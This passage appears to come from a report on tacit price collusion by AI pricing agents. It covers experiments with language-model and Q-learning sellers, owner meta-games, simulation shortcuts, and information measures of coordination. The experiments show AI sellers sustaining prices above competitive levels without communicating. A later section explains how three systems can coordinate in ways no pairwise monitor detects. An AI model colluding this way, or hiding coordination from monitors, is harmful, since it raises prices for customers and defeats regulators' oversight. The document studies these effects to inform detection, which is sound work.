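The fall may have occurred because larger groups had more trouble arriving at a common price, since four sellers took almost three times as long as two. Impatience does not seem to explain it. If a price cut leads all sellers to charge the Nash price forever, a discount factor of about 0.62 is enough for five sellers to sustain the monopoly price in this market, well below the 0.95 in their instructions.

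### Two sellers that differ

In experiments with two sellers, Keppo and colleagues tested several ways the sellers could differ. Here a patient seller has a discount factor of 0.95, and a myopic seller has a discount factor of 0, so only the current period should affect its pricing.

| Pair | Average price | Above the Nash price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| Both myopic | 1.47 | 0% |
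| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 | 10% |
| One can't see its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Language model and Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |
| Language model and Q-learning program that is still learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| Language models with 32 and 14 billion parameters | 1.78 | 21% |

The mixed pair's prices stayed 10 percent above the Nash price, even though in theory a single myopic seller is enough to end collusion because it ignores future punishment. In one run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the patient seller charged about 1.65 and the myopic one 1.60. Under the demand formula, the myopic seller would have earned the most by charging 1.55, but charging 1.60 reduced its profit by only about 1 percent. A small departure from the best reply can therefore keep prices well above the competitive level.

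Unequal data matters because a seller that can't see a price cut can't punish it. Keppo and colleagues derive how patient a seller must be when its rival detects cheating with probability ρ. With the payoffs of the two shops in the earlier repeated game, the condition is

δ ≥ 1/(1 + 3ρ).

The limit is still 0.25 if the rival always notices, but it rises to 0.40 if the rival notices half the time and to 1 if it never does. This reasoning fits the run that Keppo and colleagues describe, in which the seller with full data settled at 1.55, just below the 1.60 charged by the seller that could not see its rival's price.

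The Q-learning programs trained against each other before they played against the language model. Neither version reached stable prices with it, and Keppo and colleagues conclude that mixing the two kinds of algorithm prevents collusion entirely. The instability supports this conclusion better than the prices do. When the Q-learning program was still learning, even the lower of the pair's two final prices was 8 percent above the Nash price, about the same as for the pair with unequal data.

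When the sellers' models differed in size, the price hardly changed, but the sellers took more than twice as long to converge. In one run, the larger model held a fairly steady price while the smaller one tried many prices and eventually followed. The larger model then moved to 1.75, slightly below the smaller model's price of about 1.80.

Keppo and colleagues repeated the main comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, in five runs each. Two patient sellers charged 2.31 on average, far above the monopoly price of 1.92. The average fell to 2.00 when one seller was myopic and to 2.09 when one had less data than the other. The sellers probably earned more in these mixed pairs, although Keppo and colleagues take the lower prices as confirmation that differences weaken collusion. If both sellers charged the average price, the profit index would be 0.14 for the identical pair, 0.96 with one myopic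 seller and 0.83 with unequal data. The identical sellers charged so much that they lost many sales, and the differences brought prices closer to what a cartel would choose.

An instruction to avoid collusion had a larger effect than most of these differences. With that instruction, GPT-5 mini charged between 1.03 and 1.05, barely above the cost of 1, in three of the four pairs tested. The pair with unequal data charged 1.44, slightly below the Nash price.

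### Models from four providers

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, an October 2026 paper, Jun Yeong Lee of Pusan National University placed the cheapest model from each of four providers in the same market. The models were Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. "Gemini", "Claude", "GPT" and "DeepSeek" below refer to these small models.

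Four sellers can use four models in 35 combinations. Lee tested 11 of them: four in which all sellers used the same model, six in which two sellers used one model and two used another, and one in which each seller used a different model. Lee ran each combination 20 times for 200 periods and took the results from the last 50 periods of each run. The sellers had to maximise long-run profit, could see the last 20 periods, and wrote themselves a short plan and lesson after each period. They could not communicate. A run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of its last 50 periods.

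| Models in the market | Collusion index | Average price | Settled runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini only | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Claude only | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| GPT only | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
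| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| All four | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

The one-model markets differ widely, and the averages hide differences between runs. Claude sellers agreed on a price within 10 to 15 periods and kept it. Gemini sellers usually did the same, but in four runs they stayed at their starting price of 3.00 and earned less than half the Nash profit. Half the DeepSeek runs ended near the Nash price after a series of one-cent cuts, and the other half settled higher. GPT sellers never settled on a price. Their prices drifted above the monopoly level in 14 of 20 runs and fell below cost in two.

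By Lee's measure of what customers gain from the market, customers did slightly worse with four GPT sellers than they would have with a cartel. GPT's negative index therefore does not mean that its sellers competed. The market with all four models, by contrast, has a low index because half of its runs ended near the Nash price. Its customers gained almost as much as they would under full competition.

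### Why some mixtures collude more

Mixing models did not reduce collusion in general. The seven mixed markets had an average index of 0.31 and the four one-model markets 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two mixtures scored well above the average of their one-model markets. Gemini and Claude reached 0.92 against an average of 0.76, and Gemini and DeepSeek reached 0.73 against 0.48. But Claude and DeepSeek reached only 0.33 against an average of 0.52.

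Lee attributes the pattern to the models' opening prices and when they stop adjusting. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude always at 2.50. Both changed their prices often at first, but after period 30 Gemini did so in only 8 percent of periods and Claude in 3 percent. They also stopped responding to most price cuts. When a rival newly undercut them, Gemini cut its own price in the next period 22 percent of the time and Claude 18 percent. Markets with these models therefore tended to stay at the price they had reached by period 30, which was usually higher if Gemini was present. In the market with Claude and DeepSeek, prices started lower and DeepSeek's early cuts pulled them down further before Claude stopped adjusting.

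A model's index can thus change a great deal depending on which other models are in the market. The next table gives the index for the sellers that use each model under different mixes.

| Sellers using | Same model only | With Gemini | With Claude | With DeepSeek | With GPT | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.72 | – | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| Claude | 0.79 | 0.95 | – | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
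| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 0.87 | 0.39 | – | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| GPT | −0.15 | 0.17 | −0.32 | −0.48 | – | −0.29 |

Claude sellers earned nearly the full cartel profit when the other two sellers used Gemini, but about a quarter of the possible gain when the others used DeepSeek or GPT. DeepSeek sellers earned much more alongside Gemini sellers than alongside other DeepSeek sellers. A ranking of the models by how much each colludes with copies of itself would not have predicted either result.

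The evidence for any one mixture is weak. Lee tested seven mixed markets, and running that many tests makes it more likely that at least one looks significant by accident. After he corrected for this, none of the markets differed significantly from its one-model average by his main test. The market with all four models differed significantly by a second test, but only barely (p = 0.049). The result for Gemini and GPT is especially unreliable because Lee collected the data on two consecutive days, and this market's index was 0.05 on the first day and 0.65 on the second.

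The results are clearer on whether prices settled, which they did in 102 of the 120 runs without GPT but only 11 of the 100 with it. GPT sellers kept making small moves towards their rivals' prices, and the rivals responded, so prices kept changing. Two GPT sellers out of four were enough to have this effect on every other model, including Gemini, which settled in 19 of 20 runs on its own. Prices also failed to settle in most runs of the market with all four models, which had only one GPT seller, although the data are not enough to establish that GPT alone was responsible.

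### Predicting the full market from its pairs

Pairs of models do not seem to be enough to explain collusion, because the two-model markets did not predict the result when all four models met. The six two-model markets had an average index of 0.36, but the market with all four had an index of 0.02, with a 95 percent interval from −0.29 to 0.28.

The simple average is a slightly unfair prediction, because a two-model market also contains pairs of identical models. Four sellers make six pairs. In the market with Claude and DeepSeek, one pair consists of two Claudes, one of two DeepSeeks, and the other four of one of each. Suppose that every kind of pair has a fixed score, and a market's index is the average score of its six pairs. The one-model markets then give the scores of identical pairs, 0.79 for two Claudes and 0.24 for two DeepSeeks. The score x of a Claude–DeepSeek pair follows from

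(0.79 + 0.24 + 4x)/6 = 0.33,

so x is about 0.24. The market with all four models contains each of the six mixed pairs once. Working out their scores in the same way and averaging them gives a prediction of 0.35, so the correction hardly matters.

The prediction is 0.33 too high. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts the margin of error on this gap at about the size of the gap, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation.

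The result for the market with all four models is also uncertain because its index was still changing late in the runs. The index averaged 0.15 over the last 100 periods but 0.02 over the last 50, so it must have averaged about 0.28 over the 50 before that, not far below the level predicted from the pairs. Most of the gap therefore appeared in the last 50 periods, and only a quarter of the runs in this market had settled. Lee found in longer trial runs that little changed after period 200, but those runs covered only the one-model markets. With more periods, the index with all four models might have fallen further or recovered.

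The results from pairs are a better guide to which model earns more, at least in comparisons involving GPT. The table shows how much higher the first model's index was than the second's.

| Comparison | When only these two models are present | When all four are present |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek over GPT | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Claude over GPT | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Gemini over GPT | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek over Gemini | 0.28 | 0.03 |
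| DeepSeek over Claude | 0.12 | −0.04 |
| Claude over Gemini | 0.07 | 0.07 |

GPT earned less than every other model in every mixture, even in the full market, where its average price of 1.36 was the lowest. Lee attributes GPT's low profits to bad timing, because it tended to price above its rivals just after they had cut prices and below them just after they had raised prices.

DeepSeek earned more than each of its partners in the two-model markets, but it lost this lead when all four models competed. It had led because it charged slightly less and its partners rarely responded. With Gemini, for example, it charged 1.79 on average against Gemini's 1.85. Gemini kept the price high and DeepSeek took more of the profit, much like an outsider that benefits from a cartel. With all four models present, Claude earned the most, with an index of 0.16 against DeepSeek's 0.12 and Gemini's 0.09. *Who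 Leads and Who Collects* describes this as the same order as in the two-model markets, but DeepSeek came first in those. The difference between Claude and DeepSeek is small enough to be chance, so these results don't establish that Claude overtook DeepSeek.

There was also less profit to divide, which fits this change. DeepSeek gained most where Gemini held the price near the monopoly level. In the full market, the average price was 1.41, only 8 cents above the Nash price, so a follower had little to gain.

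### What the four-model markets leave out

Every market in these experiments has more than two sellers. When Claude and DeepSeek compete, each seller also faces another copy of its own model, so the results do not show what one Claude seller and one DeepSeek seller would do alone. Comparing Lee's markets with Fish and colleagues' two-seller markets does not show this either, because the models, the instructions and the length of the price record differ along with the number of sellers. Other experiments have paired two sellers using models from different providers, but those sellers choose quantities instead of prices.

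In the 24 untested combinations, either three sellers use one model and the fourth uses another, or two sellers share a model and the other two each use a different one. Without these results, it is hard to tell why the market with all four models colluded so little. The reason could be the variety of models, or it could be that the market had only one Gemini seller, while the two-model markets with Gemini had two. Testing a market with one Gemini and three Claudes, or one with two Geminis, one Claude and one DeepSeek, would help separate these explanations.

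All four models are small, received the same instruction, and did little or no reasoning before setting a price. Lee expects their ranking to be out of date soon and notes that larger models may behave differently. The broader pattern, in which one model sets the price level, another keeps that level from settling, and others collect the profit, might last longer, but the evidence for it also comes from this paper alone.

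### German petrol stations

Real markets offer some evidence that the effect of a pricing program depends on what rivals use. The 28 percent rise in margins mentioned earlier comes from a 2024 study by Assad, Clark and two colleagues of German markets with two petrol stations. Bichler and colleagues report that margins rose by this much when both stations had adopted pricing software. *Who Leads and Who Collects* adds that margins did not rise when only one had.

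Prices did not change at stations that used the software but had no local competitors. These stations should also have gained if the software raised margins just by finding better prices for a given set of customers. That they didn't makes it more likely that the increase came from how the programs reacted to each other.

Adding up the effects of single adoptions would have predicted no increase in margins when two petrol stations both adopt pricing software, so their effects have to be studied at least in pairs. The study cannot show whether pairs are enough when there are more stations. It also cannot show whether stations with different software would have raised their margins as much as stations with the same software, because it distinguishes stations only by whether they used pricing software. The experiments with language models also vary which system each seller used.

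## Why collusion learned with one set of rivals may not carry over to another

If a tester trains two pricing programs together and they collude, each may have adapted so closely to the other's behavior that neither would collude with any other program.

### Habits that suit one partner

The two shops earn 4 each when both charge the high price. Suppose A's program always charges the high price, while B's starts high and then copies A's previous price, a strategy known as tit for tat. Each shop then earns 4 in every period. If B's program is replaced by one that always charges the low price, A keeps charging the high price and earns 0 in every period. With tit for tat, A would earn 0 in the first period and 1 in each later period. Testing the original pair would not reveal A's weakness, because two tit-for-tat programs also earn 4 each.

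Two programs that have each learned to collude with another rival can also fail to collude with each other. Suppose a program that bids alone for a contract earns 4, and two that bid against each other earn 1 each. A pair learns to take turns, with one program bidding only for odd-numbered contracts and the other only for even-numbered ones, so each earns 2 per contract on average. A second pair, trained separately, learns the same arrangement. If the two odd-numbered bidders then meet, they both bid for every odd contract and ignore every even one. Each earns 0.5 per contract on average, less than the 1 it would have earned if neither had learned to collude and both had bid for every contract.

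AI researchers who study cooperative games call this problem zero-shot coordination. A program has to work with a new partner without any practice rounds. Programs trained only with each other often do badly at this because they learn arbitrary conventions that a new partner may not share.

Eschenbaum and Zahn, in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, moved pricing programs from the environment they were trained in to new ones. Collusion consistently broke down, and prices tended towards the Nash level. When the programs could keep learning, they colluded again, but only in their current environment. Repeated training across environments did not change this. Collusion can carry over better if the programs have fewer strategies to choose from, because they are then less able to adapt to one rival's specific behavior.

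In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) swapped partners among twelve trained pairs of Q-learning programs and had the new pairs play 100 periods without further learning. Most of the new pairs earned less than they would have by charging the competitive price, as in the example of the two odd-numbered bidders.

A rival may also try to exploit the way a program behaves. Rocher et al. (2023), in *Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets*, train a Q-learning seller against another Q-learner and then deploy it against a different program, which they call an attacker. They warn that this kind of collusion might fall outside current competition law.

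Owners can do a pricing program's initial training in a simulation, but the program relearns with a new rival in the real market, where mistakes cost money. According to Luo and colleagues, two Q-learning programs in earlier experiments took about 1.5 million periods to settle on collusion, and collusion took about 40,000 periods to return after a change of partner. If sellers update their prices every 15 minutes, the initial learning would take 43 years and the relearning 14 months.

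### The game among owners

An owner who expects to face unfamiliar rivals would not necessarily choose the program that colluded best in training, because the best choice depends on what the other owners choose, and they face the same problem. Economists call this a meta-game, in which the owners play by choosing or configuring their programs before the programs meet.

In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) built such a game for two owners of Q-learning programs. The programs sell the same product, which costs nothing to make, at a whole-number price from 0 to 6. The cheaper seller makes all the sales, which total 6 minus its price, and sellers with equal prices split them. If both charge 3, each earns 4.5, which maximizes their combined earnings. In a single round, both can charge the same price in equilibrium only if that price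 is 0 or 1. If both charge 2, for instance, each earns 4, but either could earn 5 by cutting its price to 1.

Each owner chooses its program's discount factor, learning rate (how far each new profit shifts the program's estimates) and exploration rate (the share of periods in which the program tries a random price).

Each owner chooses from ten values for each of three settings, so an owner has 1,000 options and the two owners together have a million combinations. Carissimo and colleagues simulated each combination 40 times, with each run lasting 40,000 periods. An owner's payoff was the average profit over the whole run, so experimenting with bad prices lowered it.

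In the game's one equilibrium where neither owner randomises, both choose a learning rate of 0.12, an exploration rate of 0.278 and a discount factor of 0.22. Their programs keep trying new prices and earn only slightly more than the competitive profit. These settings are also the best reply to most other settings a rival might choose.

The combinations of settings that give the two owners the highest joint profit are all asymmetric. One program learns quickly, explores often and gives future profit a lot of weight, while the other learns slowly, explores little and gives future profit little weight. The slower learner earns more, in some combinations by exploiting its rival's random prices. These combinations are not equilibria, because at least one owner would gain by changing only its own settings. Carissimo and colleagues infer that highly collusive pricing requires the owners, or someone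 acting for both, to coordinate the settings. A platform that supplies pricing programs to competing sellers could do this.

The evidence covers only part of that conclusion. Many earlier experiments let programs explore a lot at first and gradually stop. Carissimo and colleagues argue that no owner would choose this independently, but their simulations did not test that claim directly because all million combinations used fixed exploration rates. The equilibrium also depends on how owners measure success. If owners judge programs only by how they price after learning, the equilibrium discount factor rises from 0.22 to 0.99 and the exploration rate rises to 0.44. Carissimo and colleagues consider this measure unrealistic because it treats learning as free and assumes that the programs will later face the rivals they trained with.

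### Trained programs with limited time to adapt

Luo and colleagues let owners choose among programs that have already been trained. Their market is the two-seller version of the test market that Calvano introduced, with 15 possible prices. They ran 500 training games, which produced 1,000 Q-learning programs, and selected three groups:

- Weak colluders gained little with their training partner.
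- Exploitable colluders did well with their training partner but badly against a rival that chose the best reply to them.
- Robust colluders did well in both cases.

An owner picks one of these groups, or an untrained program, and a learning rate, which sets how fast the program adapts. Luo and colleagues then drew programs at random from the chosen groups, never matching two that had trained together. The programs played for 10,000 periods, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes.

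When both sellers had a cost of 1, they still colluded. In one equilibrium, both owners chose exploitable colluders that adapt quickly, and the collusion index reached about 0.7. In another, owners chose exploitable colluders about half the time and robust ones otherwise, and the index was about 0.5. Pairs that had trained together had an index above 0.8 with little or no adaptation.

Losses during adaptation reduce these figures. In the first equilibrium, the sellers' average payoff is 0.28, or an index of about 0.5. The index is probably lower because the average includes the early periods, when the sellers were still adjusting to each other. The published payoffs for the second equilibrium give an index of about 0.35. With only 3,000 periods, owners choose robust colluders 83 percent of the time and weak ones otherwise, which gives an index of about 0.2 by the same calculation. A shorter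 run leaves less time to recover from being exploited, so owners prefer programs that are safe from the start.

Collusion largely disappeared when one seller's cost was 1 and the other's was 0.8. The lower-cost seller's owner chose programs that collude weakly, because it earned more by using its cost advantage than by keeping prices high. Calvano and colleagues found a collusion index of 0.76 with an even larger cost difference, but their two programs had identical settings. Experiments that give both sellers the same settings can therefore overstate how much collusion would survive if each owner chose its own.

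The equilibria with equal costs weaken the claim that collusion requires coordinated settings. Each owner could privately train two programs against each other and deploy one, without contacting the rival. This still assumes that the owners know the market well, since Luo and colleagues trained the programs with the same costs and demand that the programs faced later. The two studies also use different markets, so training alone may not explain their different results.

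Whether a program is a good choice also depends on the type of algorithm it faces. Luo and colleagues repeated the exercise with UCB, an algorithm that adds a bonus to the estimated profit of prices it has rarely tried and picks the price with the highest total. UCB programs colluded more with each other than Q-learning programs did, but were easier to exploit. An untrained Q-learning program was a poor choice among trained Q-learning programs, but it became part of the equilibrium when owners could choose it in the UCB meta-game.

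Language models carried collusion over to new partners more easily. Luo and colleagues had GPT-5 mini choose among four prices in runs of 50 periods, and varied the advice in the prompt and the record of earlier games. With no advice and no record, the model charged the competitive price unless the run started from high prices. Two other versions colluded almost perfectly, both with copies of themselves and with each other. One was advised to predict its rival and respond accordingly, and had a record of games against tit for tat. The other had no advice and a record of games against a robust Q-learning colluder.

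The version with the tit-for-tat record could even restore high prices after a long spell of competition. But a record alone did not produce collusion. The model was among the weak colluders when it had the Q-learning colluder's record and a warning that its rival might learn the best reply to it. Only six versions took part in this meta-game, and owners with more versions to choose from might have found one that did better against the colluding pair.

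### Simulating a market with many sellers

Both meta-games have two owners. Carissimo and colleagues report that running their million combinations of settings took a week with parallel computing and would have taken about 4,630 days on a single processor. With three owners there are about 167 million combinations, even if those that differ only in which owner has which settings are counted once, and running them at the same speed would take 167 weeks.

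*Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys the standard method for such problems. An analyst chooses a list of programs, simulates markets that contain them and records each program's average payoff. The analyst then looks for equilibria in the resulting payoff table, as in any other game. Luo and colleagues used this method for their two-seller market.

If the sellers differ only in the program they use, a market's composition is fully described by how many sellers use each one. With n sellers and k programs, the number of compositions is

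C(n + k − 1, k − 1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Four sellers and four programs give 35 compositions, of which Lee's pricing experiments covered 11. Ten sellers and ten programs give 92,378.

An example from Wellman and colleagues shows why the number of players matters as well as the programs. Bidders compete for a series of goods, and each always bids a fixed share (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7) of what the next good would add to the value of those it has already won. The table shows what a bidder earns when everyone else uses a share of 0.3.

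| | It also bids 0.3 | It switches to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Three bidders | 51.5 | 44.2 |
| Five bidders | 37.6 | 39.2 |

Low bids are an equilibrium with three bidders because no bidder gains by switching, but with five, a bidder gains by raising its bid. Someone who tested the programs only in a group of three would therefore wrongly conclude that they would keep bids low in a group of five.

Checking whether a known market is in equilibrium takes much less computation than searching for an equilibrium. The analyst needs to simulate only that market and every market that could result if one seller switched programs. For ten sellers and ten programs, that is at most 91 of the 92,378 possible compositions. But the check covers only the programs on the list. When Luo and colleagues offered owners a finer choice of learning rates, the equilibria they found no longer included the exploitable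 colluders, and the index was about 0.4.

### Replacing a large market with a smaller one

When the analyst doesn't know which composition to expect, it helps to approximate the market by a game with fewer players. One common way is deviation-preserving reduction. To reduce ten sellers to four players, the analyst takes these steps:

1. Pick a program for one player, say a, and programs for the other three, say b, b and c.
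2. Build a market of ten in which one seller uses a and each of the other three players stands for three sellers. The market then has one a, six b's and three c's.
3. Simulate this market and record only the payoff of the seller that uses a.
4. Enter that payoff in the four-player table as what a earns against b, b and c.
5. Repeat this for every choice of programs, and look for an equilibrium in the completed table.

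When a reduction from n sellers to p players is used to calculate one seller's payoff, each of the other players stands for (n − 1)/(p − 1) sellers. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Validate Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2016) applies this to a financial market, reducing 25 traders to five players and leaving the single market maker as it is. When calculating one trader's payoff, each of the other four players stands for six traders.

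The method is named for how it treats a player that changes its program. Only one seller switches in the small game, as in the full market. An older method, hierarchical reduction, lets each player control an equal block of sellers, so a whole block switches at once. Suppose ten sellers of an identical good share a monopoly profit of 1, so each earns 0.1. A lone seller that slightly undercuts the others earns almost 1, but five that undercut together earn only about 0.2 each. Reducing the market to two blocks of five would therefore greatly understate what a single seller gains by undercutting.

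Deviation-preserving reduction correctly identifies every equilibrium in which all sellers use the same program, if the simulated payoffs are accurate and the sellers are interchangeable. Checking such an equilibrium requires only the payoffs when every seller uses that program and the payoffs when one seller switches, and the reduced game contains both.

Learned collusion can fail when sellers use different programs. In the four-firm market of d'Aspremont and colleagues, each firm either joins a cartel or stays out. The table shows how much a firm gains by joining, depending on how many of the other three have joined.

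| Other firms in the cartel | Gain from joining |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0020 |
| 1 | 0.0043 |
| 2 | 0.0032 |
| 3 | −0.0026 |

Suppose every firm joins with the same probability, x. In equilibrium, joining and staying out must pay the same on average. With all four rows, this gives x = 0.83, or about 3.3 members on average. Reduced to two players, the game has one firm facing three others that all make the same choice, so only the first and last rows remain. The condition becomes

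0.0020(1 − x) = 0.0026x,

which gives x = 0.43, or about 1.7 members. The reduction predicts a cartel about half the true size, because it leaves out the cases in which joining is most profitable.

The usual accuracy check might not catch this mistake. Analysts measure an approximation by its regret, which is how much a single player could gain in the full game by departing from the proposed equilibrium. In the cartel example, a firm that joined for certain, instead of with probability 0.43, would gain only 0.0017, about 1 percent of its payoff. Wellman and colleagues report that the method has been reasonably accurate in a range of games, including a study of financial markets with up to 216 agents where it caused little regret, but they warn that reductions can be arbitrarily bad in the worst case. Low regret is not enough when studying collusion, because the number of sellers that collude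 matters to buyers even when each seller is almost indifferent about joining.

The savings explain why analysts accept this risk. The table compares the number of simulated markets needed for ten programs.

| Method | Markets to simulate |
|---|---|
| Every composition of ten sellers | 92,378 |
| Reduction to four players | 2,200 |
| Reduction to two players | 100 |
| Every pair of programs alone | 55 |

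Testing pairs alone takes the least computation, but it cuts the number of sellers from ten to two. A reduction to two players needs 45 more simulations and keeps all ten sellers in the market. However, one seller always faces nine that use the same program, so this method can't show what happens when a seller faces a mixture of programs.

With Lee's four models and four sellers, a reduction to two players would require 16 of the 35 possible compositions. Lee didn't test 12 of these, in which three sellers use one model and the fourth uses another. The reduction would also leave out the market with all four models, where the collusion index was close to zero. An analyst could use the reduction only to find likely compositions, then simulate those in full, along with the markets that would result if one seller switched models.

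## Group coordination that no pair of systems reveals

Three systems can follow a common rule that can't be detected by observing any two of them. Someone who compared the systems only in pairs would conclude that they act independently, however much data they collected.

### An exclusive-or among three shops

Mutual information measures how much knowing one system's choice reduces the uncertainty about another's. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. If shop A picks a high or low price by tossing a coin and shop B always copies it, A's price removes all doubt about B's, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If B tosses its own coin, the mutual information is 0. In general,

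I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))],

which compares how often each pair of choices occurs with how often it would occur by chance. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, point out that mutual information is zero only if the two variables are entirely independent, whereas correlation can miss some relationships.

Now suppose A and B each toss a coin, and shop C charges the high price only when A's and B's prices differ. Logicians call this rule exclusive-or. It allows four outcomes, all equally likely:

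| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low |
| Low | High | High |
| High | Low | High |
| High | High | Low |

In any two columns, each of the four price combinations appears exactly once, so the two prices are independent and their mutual information is 0. Yet any two prices determine the third. Together the three prices have 2 bits of uncertainty, compared with 3 for three independent coin flips, so the rule creates 1 bit of dependence among the shops.

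No test of pairs can detect this rule, because each pair's prices look exactly like independent coin tosses. A monitor who sees only A and B, perhaps because C sells on another platform, can't detect it either. Testing trios may not be enough. Suppose instead that A, B and C all set their prices by coin toss, and a fourth shop charges the high price only when an odd number of them do. Then the prices in every trio look independent too.

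Exclusive-or is an extreme case, and more familiar forms of collusion are visible when comparing two systems at a time. Suppose three bidders secretly pick a winner at random for each contract, and only the winner bids low. When one bidder bids low, the other two never do, and the mutual information between any two bidders' bids is 0.25 bits.

### Payoffs that smaller groups do not explain

Payoffs have a similar measure, which the economist John Harsanyi introduced. A group's Harsanyi dividend is the part of its worth that its subgroups do not explain. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) gives the calculation, which starts with single players and works upwards:

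dividend of S = v(S) − the dividends of all smaller groups within S.

In the three-player majority game, a player alone gets nothing and any pair gets the whole unit, so each pair has a dividend of 1. All three players together also get only one unit, so the trio's dividend is 1 − 3 = −2. The negative dividend corrects for counting the same unit three times, once for each pair that could claim it, and doesn't mean that a third player destroys anything.

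A group can also be worth a lot and have no dividend. *Weighted Proportional Toll Sharing on General Highway Networks* (2026) gives an example in which a trio is worth 90, but two of its pairs have dividends of 60 and 30, which add up to the full 90. The payoff counterpart of exclusive-or is a scheme that earns 1 if all three sellers take part and nothing otherwise. Every pair's dividend is 0 and the trio's is 1, so a tester who measured only pairs would find no reason for anyone to collude.

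Scoring each system separately can hide even the dividends of pairs. The Shapley value, a standard way to credit players for a group's payoff, splits every dividend equally among the group's members. *What Semivalues Cannot See* (2026) shows that with four players, the pairs' dividends can cancel out in every player's score, which is impossible with three. Suppose A and B gain 1 together, as do C and D, while A and C lose 1 together, as do B and D. Every player's Shapley value is then 0, the same as if no group gained or lost anything, even though A and B have a reason to team up.

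The dividend is calculated from a single worth for each group, so it assumes no externalities. In the four-firm quantity market, the dividend of A and B is −0.018 if C and D compete and −0.014 if they collude. An analyst would need a separate set of dividends for every way the outsiders might group themselves.

Dividends describe what a group could gain, while mutual information describes how its members behave. The three shops that follow the exclusive-or rule may earn nothing from doing so, and three sellers with a large dividend may never find a way to obtain it. Evidence of collusion therefore has to show both that the systems' behavior is connected and that the connection causes harm.

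### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Mutual information can also measure how well several systems' choices together predict an outcome, but the total does not show how the systems contribute to it. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to divide it, called partial information decomposition. With two sources and one target, it has three kinds of information:

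- Redundant information is available from either source alone.
- Unique information is available from only one of the sources.
- Synergistic information is available only from both sources together.

Liardi and colleagues illustrate the difference with two letters. The information is redundant if both letters contain the same message, and synergistic if one contains an encrypted message and the other explains how to decrypt it. In the exclusive-or example, A's and B's prices together provide 1 bit of information about C's price, all of it synergistic.

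A numerical example from Williams and Beer fits the case of the three bidders who pick a winner at random. The target is the winner's identity, and the sources are A's bid and B's bid.

1. Measure each source alone and both together. Either bid alone provides 0.918 bits about the winner. Together they identify the winner, which takes log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits.
2. For each possible winner, take the smaller of the amounts that the two bids provide, and average the results. The less informative bid always narrows three candidates to two, which is worth 0.585 bits. This is the redundant information.
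3. Subtract the redundant information from what each bid provides alone. This leaves 0.333 bits of unique information for each.
4. Subtract all of these from the total. The remaining 0.333 bits are synergistic. If neither A nor B bid low, C must have won, and neither bid could establish that alone.

The subtractions are closely related to Harsanyi's, and *Values of Games for Information Decomposition* (2022) uses his dividends to study information directly.

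### Ten language models guessing a number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used these ideas to test whether groups of language models coordinate. In each group, ten agents running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, trying to make their guesses add up to a hidden number. The agents could not communicate, did not know how many others there were, and learned only whether the group's total was too high or too low. The designer wanted this coordination, but a group of colluding systems might face the same problem of dividing up roles without messages.

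Ten agents that all reason alike will usually fail to make their guesses add up to the hidden number. Suppose the number is 83. If everyone guesses 8, the total is 80, and if everyone then guesses 9, it is 90. The group can go back and forth forever unless some agents guess 8 while others guess 9.

Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The second prompt also gave each agent a persona, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third added an instruction to consider what the other agents might guess and adjust to them.

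The prompts did not significantly change how often groups succeeded. Agents differed more consistently from one another when they had personas, and most of all when they also had to think about the others. Three agents' current guesses reliably helped predict the group's next error only with this third prompt.

Riedl measured two quantities in the first ten rounds to see how coordination related to success. Synergy was the information about two agents' next guesses that came only from combining both agents' earlier guesses. Redundancy was the information that either agent's guess provided alone, which Riedl interprets as alignment on a shared goal. Neither quantity predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both succeeded more often (p = 0.014). This fits the task, since agents have to pursue the same total while making different guesses. A further analysis of whether the third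 prompt improved performance by increasing synergy was inconclusive (p = 0.053).

Riedl also measured how much better three agents' guesses predicted the group's next error than the best pair among them did. With GPT-4.1 and either persona prompt, the gain was around zero. Trios were therefore not needed to explain the coordination Riedl found there, although the test could have missed a pattern among four or more agents. In repeat experiments with other models, trios added information in joint tests for Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3, but not for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Pairs may therefore be enough to describe groups of one model but not groups of another, even in the same game.

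### Should claims of emergence rest on these measures?

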